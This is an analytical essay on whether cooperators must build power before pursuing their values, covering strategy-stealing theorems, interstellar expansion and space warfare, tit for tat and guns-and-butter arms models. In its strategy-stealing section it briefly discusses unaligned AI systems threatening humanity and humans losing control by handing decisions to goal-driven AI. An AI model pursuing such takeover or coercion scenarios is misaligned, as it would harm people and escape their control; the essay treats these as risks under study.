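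Growth is fairly easy to measure, but the risk is not, because the people estimating it would have to judge how likely they and their successors are to betray the plan, and most people think well of themselves. Suppose the leaders believe the risk is 3% a year when it is really 6%. They expect 100 units to become an average of 250 after 50 years of waiting, but the actual average is 52.

A coalition might instead switch from building power to pursuing its values once defence has enough of an advantage over attack to make its holdings secure. But it can't be certain that its defences will hold until somebody attacks them, and members who want to keep building power can always point to a weakness as a reason to delay.

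Announcing a date in advance avoids some of this, but a rival would also know the date and may wait until the coalition starts funding clinics. A promise to switch once the danger has passed is harder for the rival to plan around, but the coalition can put off the switch much more easily. A partial switch would reduce both problems. The coalition could raise its spending on clinics from a tenth of its income to a fifth, see whether its rivals take advantage, and go further if they don't.

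### If the competition never ends

In an endless contest, a coalition can keep making the choice that looks best and never do any good. If its resources grow 5% a year and it runs a 3% annual risk of losing everything, it does better on average by waiting another year. As long as those rates stay the same, that is true every year. After 1,000 years the coalition has about one chance in 17 trillion of having anything left to spend, and the average is still rising only because the fortune in that one case would be so large. This is why some cells in the earlier table are marked "no best plan".

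If the coalition doesn't need to keep up with anyone, it can solve this by spending part of its return on its values every year, so it never has to find the right moment to switch. But if its safety depends on its share of the total, a rival that spends nothing will defeat it. The coalition then needs limits on the rival, such as the tax described earlier, or territory that is easy to defend.

A coalition that can get neither may have to treat its own defeat as the end date. If it starts with 100 units and expects to lose everything in 30 years, the best plan is to reinvest its income for ten years and then spend all of it for 20. It would spend 163 units in total, 13 more than if it had spent its income from the start, but the people who needed its clinics would have waited ten years.

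## Whether cooperators can copy what defectors do

In the models of saving, a coalition and its rival both earned a 5% return. Suppose the coalition earns only 4% because it won't use some of the rival's methods. If both start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, the coalition's share of the total falls from 50% to 28% after a century. It can't close the gap by saving more, since it already saves everything. A power-first strategy therefore depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. The clearest support for that assumption comes from Jessica Taylor, who proved versions of it in simplified games.

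### What a majority can guarantee itself

Taylor studied unit-sum games, in which n players divide a fixed total. Each player chooses an action, and each player's share depends on everyone's actions and on some unknown fact about the world. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if the shares don't depend on who the players are, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random, and every player belongs to exactly one coalition.

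She proves that for any number of players and any ε above zero, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which any coalition with more than half the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε.

She proved this with a game that rewards players for choosing the most popular action. Suppose ten players each pick a number from 1 to 100, and those who picked the most common number split the prize. Six of them form a coalition, draw a number at random and all pick it, so their number must win. Each of the four outsiders has a one in 100 chance of guessing it and would then get at most a seventh of the prize. Together the outsiders can expect less than 0.6% of the prize, and even less if there are more numbers to choose from.

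A minority can therefore end up with almost nothing even when the rules treat every player alike. The majority in this game does need to keep the number secret, since the outsiders would get 40% of the prize if they found it out.

Taylor's other theorem applies to large coalitions in every symmetric unit-sum game. Suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. Then for any given policies of the other coalitions, it has a policy that gets it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

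In the proof, the larger group copies the smaller one's method. Suppose 90 players face a coalition of ten. The 90 divide into nine teams of ten, and each team chooses its actions by the same method as the coalition but makes its own random draws. All ten teams now play the same way, and the rules are the same for every player, so each team's expected share is a tenth of the total and the 90 players together expect nine tenths. The nine teams don't have to share secrets with each other, which helps because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round.

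If the majority doesn't divide evenly into teams of the right size, some members have no team, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

| Coalition's share of the players | Share of the total it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 51% | 50% |
| 66% | 50% |
| 70% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

### A majority that loses

A reply to Taylor's theorem describes a symmetric game in which a majority loses to a minority. Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour each pay 1, and those who chose the less common colour split the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays. The gains and losses always add up to zero.

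Two of the players form a pair, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The remaining three form a trio, which may even see the pair's choices before choosing.

| The trio's choices | Pair's result | Trio's result |
|---|---|---|
| All three pick the same colour | +3 | −3 |
| Two pick one colour and one picks the other | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If the trio all pick blue, four players pay 1 each to the one player who picked red. That player belongs to the pair, so the pair gains 4 and loses 1. If the trio splits, three players pay 1 each and the other two collect 1.5 each. The pair has one player in each group, so it still gains 0.5 overall.

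This doesn't contradict Taylor. Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by five turns the game into a unit-sum game, in which the trio has 60% of the players and gets 50% of the total, exactly what her theorem guarantees a coalition of that size. The belief that a majority can always do as well as its opponents depends on the majority being able to divide into complete copies of them. Two members of the trio can copy the pair and gain half a unit between them, but the third has nobody to pair with and loses 1. With seven players, a coalition of four would beat a coalition of three by splitting two and two.

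In Christiano's case of 99% against 1%, the majority divides exactly into 99 groups the size of the minority, so the problem doesn't arise. It matters more when the two sides are close in size. A coalition with 60% of the world's resources can't count on keeping 60%, even in a symmetric contest, and its members may be tempted to abandon whoever has no partner.

The theorem also requires the majority to know how its opponents choose their actions. Taylor pointed out that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. So a coalition would have to copy how a rival chooses a plan to suit its circumstances, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from the rival's actions.

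One of Christiano's readers illustrated another difficulty with a duel between two cowboys. If Fred's strategy is to shoot first, Bob can't copy it after Fred has fired. Another reader replied that strategy-stealing only requires that an equally good strategy exist, not that anyone watch a rival and repeat its moves. Bob could have planned to shoot first as well. But he would have to know that he was in a duel, and a small group planning a surprise attack would try to keep its targets from knowing they were in a conflict. The first reader guessed that with today's weapons, a hidden group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning.

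### Advantages that cooperators can't copy

Taylor's proofs apply only if the rules treat everyone alike. Christiano listed eleven ways this assumption might fail in the real struggle for influence, and Carlsmith suggested more. Nearly all of them fall into four groups.

| Why a cooperator can't copy its rival | Christiano's list | Carlsmith's additions |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses to use the method | Ruthless expansion by rivals who care only about the long run | Lying, cheating and stealing; methods that rely on suffering, exploitation or tyranny |
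| It has something to protect | Human bodies; human minds that others could manipulate; present needs | The expense of preventing value drift |
| It won't take the risk or make the threat | Recklessness; threats in bargaining | Acting without stopping to reflect |
| Its rival is better at persuasion, coordination or controlling AI | AI systems and institutions with aims of their own; values that spread more easily; rivals who unite more easily; value drift between generations | None beyond Christiano's |

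The one item outside these groups is the possibility that much of our influence comes through computer simulations of civilisations like ours. Christiano saw no particular reason to think strategy-stealing would fail in that case.

Cooperators may refuse to use some methods, such as ruthless expansion. Christiano thought that a rival who cared only about the distant future might be more willing to expand ruthlessly than people who also care about the present. He tentatively expected such differences to have little effect, because most of what people want in the short run is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources. Carlsmith has a broader worry that the most competitive way to organise a society might turn out to be tyranny. Liberal societies have done well so far, but Carlsmith notes that this evidence covers only about a hundred years and a few of the possible political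 systems. Wei Dai added that a rival might deliberately choose a method that caused great suffering so that nobody else would copy it. Christiano was unsure whether this was possible.

People also have bodies to protect. An AI system that wants only paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people rely on. People can't make the same threat in return, although the AI may depend on complicated infrastructure that is just as easy to damage. Christiano thought people could, as a last resort, go into storage until the danger had passed. He expected most people to hate this idea, but thought it would almost certainly be unnecessary.

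A small group can sometimes gain from a threat that would do little for a large one. Suppose people who want one kind of future hold 99% of the power, and people who want another hold 1%. If the minority can destroy the world, it can demand an even split. The majority gains little from the same threat, because it already has almost everything and would lose it by carrying the threat out. Christiano had no firm view of how serious this was, but could imagine it being a big problem. He was less worried about reckless rivals who risk destroying the world by accident, because he thought it much easier to cause extinction on purpose.

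He considered control of AI the most important way the assumption was likely to fail. If people can build powerful AI systems but can't choose their aims, building one helps only people who already share its aims. For instance, if every advanced system aimed to make paperclips, nobody with other aims could use the strategy of building one. He was less concerned about institutions that pursue their own aims, because he thought they were still much weaker than the people in them. He worried more about differences in persuasiveness than about threats to human bodies, partly because those differences could matter before anyone builds powerful AI.

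Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to be useful. Some of his readers thought his list showed it to be mostly false, but the list doesn't establish how large the combined effect is. Some of the items could also favour either side, as a member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out. Carlsmith agreed that a rival with bad values might also have scruples or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith also doubted that anyone could rank strategies from least to most competitive, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Copying a stronger rival may therefore work less well than finding a contest in which the rival is weak.

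### Copying a rival that knows what it wants

Dai doubted that agents who are unsure of their values could copy a rival with a fixed goal. A paperclip maximiser can judge every factory, patent and alliance by how many paperclips it will lead to. People who don't yet know what they want from the distant future can't do this. If their AI system follows only their wishes for the near future, it can't either, because it has no final goal to plan for.

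Christiano replied that the strategy-stealing assumption is supposed to bridge this gap. It holds that a good plan for a fixed goal can become a good plan for gaining flexible influence. Even an AI system that understood nothing about its owners could look for a strategy that helps with many different goals. If the owners expected a rival's resources to be more useful than their own, the system would serve them best by gathering the same resources.

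Dai answered that people can know a rival is doing better and still be unable to match it. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program may see that it is getting the better position, but can keep up only by handing every decision to another program that plays purely to win. The player's own preferences about how to play then have no effect on the game. Christiano had said just before this that he probably wouldn't have time to continue the discussion.

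Christiano's answer works well for money and energy, because a coalition can tell they will be useful before it knows what for. It works less well for the other resources Dai lists, such as strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take a long time to develop. An agent with a fixed goal knows early which of these it will need, while a coalition that keeps its options open may have to acquire several and later find that it needed only one.

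### What a 1% gain in speed is worth

Locusts can beat a coalition without a secret strategy. In the example from Carlsmith's talk, they burn each galaxy they reach to get to the next one 1% faster. Over 10 billion light years, this would leave the coalition 100 million light years behind. The handicap Shulman guessed, a trillionth, would leave it 0.01 light years behind.

In the earlier model of two civilisations that start 10 light years apart, a handicap of a trillionth left the slower one with almost half the territory within 10 billion light years. The next table shows what the slower one gets with a handicap of 1% at different starting distances.

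| Distance between the starting points | What the slower civilisation gets |
|---|---|
| 10 light years | A region about 1,000 light years across |
| 2.5 million light years | A region about 250 million light years across, or two millionths of the territory |
| 150 million light years | About a quarter of the territory |

A region 1,000 light years across is a small part of one galaxy. In the second row, the civilisations start in neighbouring galaxies, about 2.5 million light years apart, and the slower one still loses nearly everything.

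The Locusts could gain only so much speed, because nothing can travel faster than light. If the coalition's probes already fly at 99.9% of the speed of light, no rival can fly more than about 0.1% faster. Each increase in speed also takes more energy than the last. According to figures in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, each kilogram needs about 5.5 × 10^17 joules to reach 99% of light speed and 1.9 × 10^18 to reach 99.9%. The Locusts would use three and a half times as much energy to go 0.9% faster. But a speed handicap of 0.1% would still be disastrous for civilisations that started 10 light years apart. Burning a galaxy might also help the Locusts launch their next probes sooner.

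The coalition could keep up by burning galaxies itself, but it would then have less left for whatever it wanted to do with them. A paperclip maximiser that burned galaxies would likewise have less left to make into paperclips. Suppose the two compete for 1,000 galaxies, and burning uses up 40% of each galaxy the burner takes. If only one of them burns, it reaches all 1,000 first. The table shows how much each has left, as the equivalent number of unburned galaxies, with the coalition's number first.

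| | Maximiser preserves | Maximiser burns |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition preserves** | 500, 500 | 0, 600 |
| **Coalition burns** | 600, 0 | 300, 300 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to stop burning would raise both sides from 300 galaxies to 500. Each side would still need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement, across distances that light takes millions of years to cross. If burning used up more than half of each galaxy, neither side would gain by burning alone, though each would still want to burn if the other did.

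The numbers in the table would be different for Locusts because they don't want to have anything left. If both sides burn, the Locusts consume 500 galaxies at full speed. If both sides preserve, they get 500 galaxies later and have to preserve them, which they don't want to do. They would also reach fewer galaxies before the expansion of space put the rest out of reach, since travelling 1% slower shrinks the reachable volume by about 3%. An agreement to preserve would therefore make them worse off by their own standards.

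### Whether a galaxy can defend itself

Losing the race for empty galaxies would be less dangerous if the coalition could defend the ones it reached. Suppose the coalition owns 20 units of resources and the Locusts own 80. If an attacker needs ten units to overcome one unit of defence, the coalition can protect itself with 8 units and use the other 12 for its values. If an attacker needs only four, the coalition must use all 20 for defence.

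Carlsmith says people keep telling him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, and their confidence surprises him. One commenter on his talk put the chance at about 80%, arguing that distance makes attacks slow and means they take a lot of resources. The commenter also argued that whoever reaches a resource first can use a small part of it for defence, and an attacker would then have to use far more.

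Millidge (2025) gives a fuller version of this argument in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, though he notes that he isn't a physicist. He imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each can use most of its galaxy's energy, and neither can break the known laws of physics. He considers three kinds of weapon: lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

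Lasers give no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Millidge estimates that a whole galaxy could direct about 10^35 watts at one target, enough to tear apart an Earth-like planet in about a thousandth of a second if all of it hits. But the attackers see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict where a star will be after those five million years, but a habitat that changes its speed by one metre per second soon after the light they see has left it could end up 1,000 times as far from its expected position as Earth is from the Sun.

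Millidge thinks that laser arrays a few thousand kilometres across could hit targets a few hundred kilometres wide in the other galaxy. This is too optimistic, because light spreads out as it travels. The width of the spot is roughly 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the array. For a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre and a distance of 2.5 million light years, the formula gives these results:

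| Width of the laser array | Width of the spot |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 30 billion km |
| 10,000 km | 3 million km |
| 100 million km | 300 km |

An array would therefore need to be about two thirds as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun to focus as tightly as Millidge suggests. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* uses the same formula to argue that beams can work as weapons between stars but not between galaxies. However, it calculates that a one-kilometre laser would produce a spot about 3 light years wide, which is a thousand times too large. At this distance, the defender is protected mainly by the attackers not knowing where to aim, since diffraction alone doesn't make lasers harmless. If arrays spread across a whole galaxy, each 10,000 km wide, delivered Millidge's 10^35 watts to the same spot, they would still destroy an Earth-sized planet in a minute or two.

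Projectiles solve the aiming problem because they can carry sensors and steer as they approach. They travel slower than light, so the defenders may see them coming. If the defenders notice the launch, they have about 280,000 years of warning for a projectile at 90% of light speed, and 2,500 years for one at 99.9%. Instead of destroying it, the defenders can blind its sensors with lasers and push it slightly off course, and it will probably fly through the galaxy without hitting anything.

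*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, objects that this push is far from trivial. It estimates that diverting a million-tonne projectile travelling at 90% of light speed from one light hour away would take about 10^20 joules. But the projectile would carry about 10^26 joules, so the attacker would still use roughly a million times as much energy as the defender. The critique also predicts that the defence will win, but notes that Millidge's result depends partly on assuming that the two sides are equal. An attacker with vastly more resources might send more projectiles than the defenders could deal with.

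Invasion fleets are the least promising weapon because they have to slow down. Rockets would need to carry fuel for this, and their exhaust would point at the defenders and could warn them of the attack. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel, but it would also give off radiation that the defenders could see. The invaders would then have to fight an established civilisation without any industry of their own nearby.

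Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use up more resources in such a war than it could gain. This should discourage Locusts too, since they would have less left for expansion. He makes an exception for attackers who hate their enemy enough to accept the loss, and for defenders who are too young or careless to have prepared. Defence dominance also would not help a coalition that loses the race to empty galaxies, because it would make the Locusts' early gains harder to reverse.

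Others expect attackers to have the advantage. *Colder Wars* claims that the threat of retaliation won't prevent wars in space and that pre-emptive strikes are nearly certain. It compares this to the early Cold War argument that the United States should attack Russia before Russia had many nuclear weapons. The comparison fits Millidge's exception for unprepared defenders and suggests that the dangerous time comes before both sides have spread out.

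*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours whoever seizes the initiative, and that states should defend themselves by counterattacking immediately. It concerns rivalry between states, whose satellites mostly orbit so close to Earth that a signal crosses the battlefield in a fraction of a second. Its argument is therefore compatible with Millidge's view of wars between galaxies. A coalition might be safe once it has settled other galaxies but extremely vulnerable while it still lives around one planet.

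Speed may also create dangers. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel moving so close to the speed of light that its clocks run about 10,000 times slower than those in the surrounding galaxy. If it were heading towards Earth, its crew would see all of human history since the time of hunter-gatherers in less than a year. For the crew, a harmless neighbour could become a threat almost immediately, which would give them a reason to hide or to destroy others first. They could still protect themselves by following an unpredictable path.

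An attacker must also consider who else might be watching. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) compares game-theory models of the "Dark Forest", the hypothesis that civilisations stay hidden because any they meet might destroy them. Some models contain only two civilisations, each of which knows where the other is. Others allow for unseen observers, so an attacker can't be sure that nobody will strike back. Unseen observers can discourage attacks, but they can also make it dangerous for a peaceful civilisation to reveal itself. Millidge mostly leaves them out of his two-sided war, though he thinks other civilisations might see the fighting and intervene millions of years later.

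### The physics that would settle the question

A lot depends on how soon defenders could detect a cold, dark projectile. Attackers could cool it and direct its waste heat away from the target. Gas between galaxies is about ten million times thinner than gas between stars, so the projectile might give off little light until it was close. Millidge expects defenders to spot it anyway, by placing sensors far outside the galaxy and clouds of dust along the likely routes. If they detected it 100,000 light years away, they would have about 11,000 years to respond if it travelled at 90% of light speed, but only 100 years at 99.9%. Faster projectiles require more energy, so the warning time also depends on how much energy an attacker can use.

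Defenders also need to know how much they would lose by staying mobile. A shell of solar collectors around a star may be the most efficient way to use its energy, but it can't dodge a laser. Millidge proposes taking hydrogen out of the stars and storing it in billions of habitats that keep changing course. He accepts that this would be less efficient, but doesn't say by how much. If the habitats got only half as much use out of the same matter, the coalition would lose half its wealth to defence even if nobody ever attacked.

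A habitat is also harder to attack from farther away, because the area an attacker has to search after the habitat changes its speed by a given amount grows with the square of the distance. That area is about 400 billion times smaller between stars 4 light years apart than between the Milky Way and Andromeda, so a coalition that shares a galaxy with Locusts can't assume it would be as safe as one with a galaxy to itself.

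Finally, physicists would have to find out whether anyone can trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who gave defence dominance an 80% chance also guessed, based on what well-informed people had said, that some civilisation had about a 40% chance of being able to cause it. The commenter treated this as a separate danger because nobody gains resources from it. But it would make the threat in Christiano's bargaining example possible for a group with very little power. Sensors and lasers around a galaxy would not protect against it, because the destruction could begin anywhere and would arrive with almost no warning.

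## How arming against defectors affects cooperation

A coalition that builds laser arrays and fleets has fewer resources left for cooperative projects such as clinics and trade. But people who keep their promises to each other tend to get richer than people who cheat each other, and they can spend the extra wealth on defence. Which effect is larger depends on who deals with whom, and on how easily a defector can take what cooperators produce.

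### Repeated play and tit for tat

If the players in a prisoner's dilemma expect to meet again, one who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the weapons example (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 and 0 if only one defects) and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average.

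Tit for tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The table shows the average total the player on the left gets over a whole game.

| | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defector** | 14 | 10 |

A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. With an average of nine later rounds, that totals 14, compared with 30 for cooperating every time. Tit for tat stops deterring defection if the chance of another round falls below two thirds, because a player can then do better by alternating between defection and cooperation than by cooperating every time.

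Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to send him computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and played every program against every other. The first tournament had 14 entries and 200 rounds per game. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and got the highest total score. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again.

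Tit for tat won on total points without ever outscoring the player it was facing. It can't outscore an opponent because it never defects first and answers each defection only once. It won because it did well with everyone willing to cooperate, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other. A coalition that needs partners can learn from this, but one facing a single rival can't rely on it, because in the table tit for tat gets 9 points and the defector gets 14.

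Mistakes cause trouble even between well-meaning players. If one tit-for-tat player defects by accident, the two take turns retaliating until another mistake changes the pattern. Over a long enough game they average 2.25 points a round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are. The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied a more generous version, which with these payoffs forgives about one defection in three. Forgiving soon ends accidental feuds, but it also gives a constant defector about 2.3 points a round instead of 1. Arms inspectors must also choose whether to forgive when they find a violation that may have been an oversight.

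The winner of a tournament also depends on who else enters. Axelrod found that a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won his first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, where other programs exploited it and it came 24th. In a 2004 tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised each other by their opening moves. Some then let their teammates exploit them, and the team took the top three places. The team succeeded because its programs could recognise allies, which ruthless groups can do as well as kind ones.

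### How a few cooperators can grow among defectors

A single tit-for-tat player in a world of constant defectors does slightly worse than they do, with 9 points a game against their 10. A cluster of such players can do better if they often meet each other. Let p be the share of their games that they play among themselves. Their average is

30p + 9(1 − p)

This is more than 10 when 21p is more than 1, so the cluster does better than the defectors once its members play more than one in 21 of their games with each other. The defectors' average stays at about 10, because the cluster is too small for most of them to meet it. If players who do well attract imitators or have the resources to expand, the cluster will grow.

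The longer people expect to deal with each other, the fewer internal games the cluster needs.

| Chance of another round | Average length of a game | Share of games the cluster must play internally |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 rounds | more than 20% |
| 90% | 10 rounds | more than 4.8% |
| 99% | 100 rounds | more than 0.5% |

If people met at random, cooperators would have to make up almost 5% of the population to reach the middle figure. A group that makes up only 0.1% can reach it if its members meet each other about 48 times as often as they would by chance. Merchants can arrange this by trading mainly with people their friends vouch for. Choosing whom to deal with can therefore take the place of building power first, since the group never has to defeat the defectors or own more than they do.

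But it can do so only if members can recognise each other and a meeting with a defector does limited harm. In the calculation, a cooperator who meets a defector ends up just one point behind the defectors' usual score. If the defector also stole goods worth 10 points, the cluster's members would need to play more than 35% of their games with each other. And if defectors such as Locusts could kill the cooperators or take everything they had saved, no amount of trade within the cluster would help unless the cooperators could also keep them out.

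### Guns and butter

Economists study this problem with models in which each side divides its resources between weapons and useful goods, traditionally called guns and butter. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) credits Jack Hirshleifer as the first economist to argue that making a living involves a basic choice between producing things and taking them from others.

In the simplest version, a coalition and its rival each have 100 units. Every unit that a side doesn't spend on arms produces one unit of butter, and no court protects that butter. The two sides divide everything they produce in proportion to their arms, either because they bargain under threat of war or because arms decide the odds of winning it all. If G is the amount the coalition spends on arms and H is what its rival spends, the coalition gets

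G / (G + H) × (200 − G − H)

The next table shows the outcome when the rival spends 50 on arms.

| Coalition's arms | Joint output | Coalition gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 10 | 140 | 23 | 117 |
| 25 | 125 | 42 | 83 |
| 40 | 110 | 49 | 61 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 33 | 17 |

If the rival spends 50 on arms, the coalition does best by spending 50 too, and the same is true in reverse. In equilibrium, each side therefore puts half its resources into arms and gets 50. If both disarmed, each would have 100, but either could then spend a single unit on arms and take the whole joint output of 199.

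A side that doesn't arm at all against a defector loses everything here, but being a little weaker isn't disastrous. A coalition that spends 40 instead of 50 loses about 1 unit, though its rival gains 11. A power-first coalition that cares more about its share than its income would spend more than 50, because spending 75 lowers its own income by only 5 units and its rival's by 20 (bottom rows).

Arming is more wasteful when a small advantage in weapons is more decisive. Skaperdas represents decisiveness by raising each side's arms to a power m before comparing them. When m is 2, a side with twice the arms gets four fifths of the output, compared with two thirds when m is 1. At that value of 2, each side spends 67 units on arms in equilibrium and gets 33. When m is a half, each spends 33 and gets 67.

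The same number, m, affects whether countries gain by joining forces. Suppose three equally armed countries fight over a prize. When m is 1, two allies win two thirds of the time, so each gets a third of the prize on average, the same as fighting alone. When m is 2, they win four fifths of the time, so each gets 40% on average if they can share the prize without another fight.

### Why the richer side may not win

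In this model, a coalition that grows rich through cooperation is often still unsafe. In the next table, the two sides start with unequal resources, and m equals 1.

| Starting resources | Arms | What each side ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 140 and 60 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 180 and 20 | 43 and 20 | 94 and 43 |

Hirshleifer called this tendency of poorer contestants to gain on richer ones the "paradox of power". The poorer side has more to gain from weapons than from work, because the other side produces most of the output it can claim. In the last row, it spends everything on arms and more than doubles its original 20 units. It would therefore reject a treaty that disarmed both sides and let each keep its own output, though the richer side could easily afford to pay it to sign.

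Being more productive can have a similar effect. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources again, but the coalition can make two units of butter from each. It now gives up twice as much butter for every weapon, so it arms less. In equilibrium it puts 44 units into arms and its rival puts in 62. The coalition ends up with 62 units of butter and its rival with 88. Both gain from the coalition's doubled productivity, but the rival gains about three times as much.

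Skaperdas gives the example of poor tribal federations from Central Asia that conquered richer, settled states. He also mentions the philosopher and historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought the conquerors became civilised and soft and then fell to new invaders. In some models, a country would turn down a better technology even if it were free, because adopting it would weaken the country in the contest.

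Skaperdas warns against taking these results too literally. If people dislike risk, or if the two sides produce different goods that complement each other, more resources usually do bring more power. The model also assumes that the rival can reach everything the coalition makes, which isn't true when territory is easy to defend.

People can also leave a ruler who treats them badly. Grossman and Mendoza (2001), in *Butter and Guns*, modelled rulers who compete for subjects' allegiance as well as for land. This competition raises subjects' incomes to the value of what one more producer would add, whether they work or fight. A coalition that pays its soldiers well might therefore gain recruits, while a ruler who underpaid them would lose his army, but only if people are free to move.

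### Settling under threat

Rivals usually have a reason to settle, since war destroys some of what they are fighting over. But settling doesn't always mean fewer weapons. Suppose two sides contest 100 units, a war would destroy 20 of them, and each side arms itself from its own resources.

| How they divide the prize | Arms on each side | What each side gets after paying for arms |
|---|---|---|
| By war | 20 | 20 on average |
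| Peacefully, in proportion to arms | 25 | 25 |
| Peacefully, with half in proportion to arms and half split evenly | 12.5 | 37.5 |

In the middle row, each side arms more heavily than it would for a war, because the prize is larger when nobody destroys part of it. In the bottom row, arms affect only half the division, so both sides buy fewer. Skaperdas uses results like this to argue that norms against threats can reduce arming even without a higher authority to enforce them. A coalition could start building such a norm with rivals who honour agreements, while keeping enough arms in case those rivals defect.

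Trade also lets rivals gain from each other, but it may raise the value of what they are fighting over. A disputed oil field is worth more to both sides once they can sell the oil abroad. *Guns, Butter, and Openness* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2001) starts from the fact that states arm because they can't make complete long-term contracts that would prevent it. In models of this kind, the extra spending on arms can exceed the gains from trade.

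Tit for tat needs a long future, but so does the case for a war of conquest. In an example from Skaperdas, two states divide 100 units in each of two periods and spend 20 each on arms. If they settle, each gets 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, the war destroys 20 units and each gets 20 on average, but the winner eliminates the loser. In the second period it takes all 100 units and needs no arms, so each side's average before the war is 50. Let d be the value today of one unit in the second period. Both sides prefer war if

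20 + 50d > 30 + 30d

which is true whenever d is above a half. If the second period went on for ever, d would have to be above only a third. So two patient states that would gladly cooperate in Axelrod's tournaments could go to war here. In the tournaments, every player survives to the next round, but in this example a single victory removes the need to cooperate.

A long future therefore supports cooperation when power is hard to gain permanently and undermines it when one victory can decide the whole contest. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), Powell modelled two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and found conditions under which neither attacks. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), he traced revolutions, civil wars and other wasteful conflicts to a shared commitment problem, which can arise even when everyone knows the facts. A side that expects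 to become stronger may be unable to promise convincingly that it won't use its strength later. A coalition that openly plans to build power first faces this problem, because a rival who believes the plan has a reason to attack before it succeeds.

### The security dilemma

Arms that protect one state often threaten another, so each state's attempt to make itself safer can leave all of them less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that it is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

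Suppose a coalition arms against a defector, and a neighbour that would gladly cooperate sees it do so. The neighbour initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the coalition wants to conquer it, and will stay disarmed as long as it thinks that chance is below 50%. A coalition that wanted conquest would certainly arm. If a peaceful coalition would arm only one time in five, seeing the coalition arm raises the neighbour's estimate to 56%, so the neighbour arms too.

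If the neighbour could see the defector for itself, its estimate would stay at 20%. Even a peaceful coalition would have been certain to arm against that threat, so the weapons would give no information about the coalition's aims. Sharing evidence of the threat may do more to keep partners than promising to be peaceful, because a conqueror could make the same promise.

The choice of weapons can also reassure the neighbour. Suppose a peaceful coalition would choose fortresses 90% of the time and tanks otherwise, while a conqueror would choose fortresses only 30% of the time. Seeing fortresses would then lower the neighbour's estimate of the chance that it faces a conqueror from 20% to 8%, while seeing tanks would raise it to 64%. A conqueror who understood this might build a few fortresses for show, so fortresses are the strongest evidence of peaceful intent when they are expensive and leave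 little money for tanks.

A coalition that convinced everyone of its good intentions could still have to pay for arms to keep the peace. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models states that use arms to influence disputes as well as to deter attack or take territory. They can agree to limit their arms, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows. According to Fearon, the waste arises because paying for deterrence makes peace worth less to a state compared with war, which makes its neighbours less secure and leads to further arming. This can happen even if no state doubts what another wants.

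### When fighters keep defectors down

Someone outside the coalition who fights defectors might still protect cooperation. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, split equally into cooperators, defectors and fighters. Each player dealt with four neighbours. When two cooperators met, each produced one unit. A defector took between one and two units from a cooperator, who got nothing. Whenever a fighter met anyone, both staked part of their wealth and the winner took the loser's stake. Players tended to copy richer neighbours, and everyone lost a tenth of their wealth each round.

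Without fighters, defectors spread as the reward for defecting rose, and eventually wiped out cooperation. In the main version of the simulation, fighters survived if players staked more than about 40% of their wealth on contests. Fighters and cooperators then coexisted and defectors disappeared, in some cases even when a defector could take 1.8 units from a cooperator. When cooperators disappeared, wealth ran out, because fighters and defectors produced nothing without them.

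Fighters had this effect only when wealth gave a modest advantage in a contest. In the main version, a player who staked four times as much as an opponent won about 65% of the time, whereas odds proportional to the stakes would have given 80%. Cooperators were richer than fighters on average, so when wealth gave a much larger advantage, the fighters lost too often and died out. This is a problem for power-first strategies, which rely on wealth to win contests.

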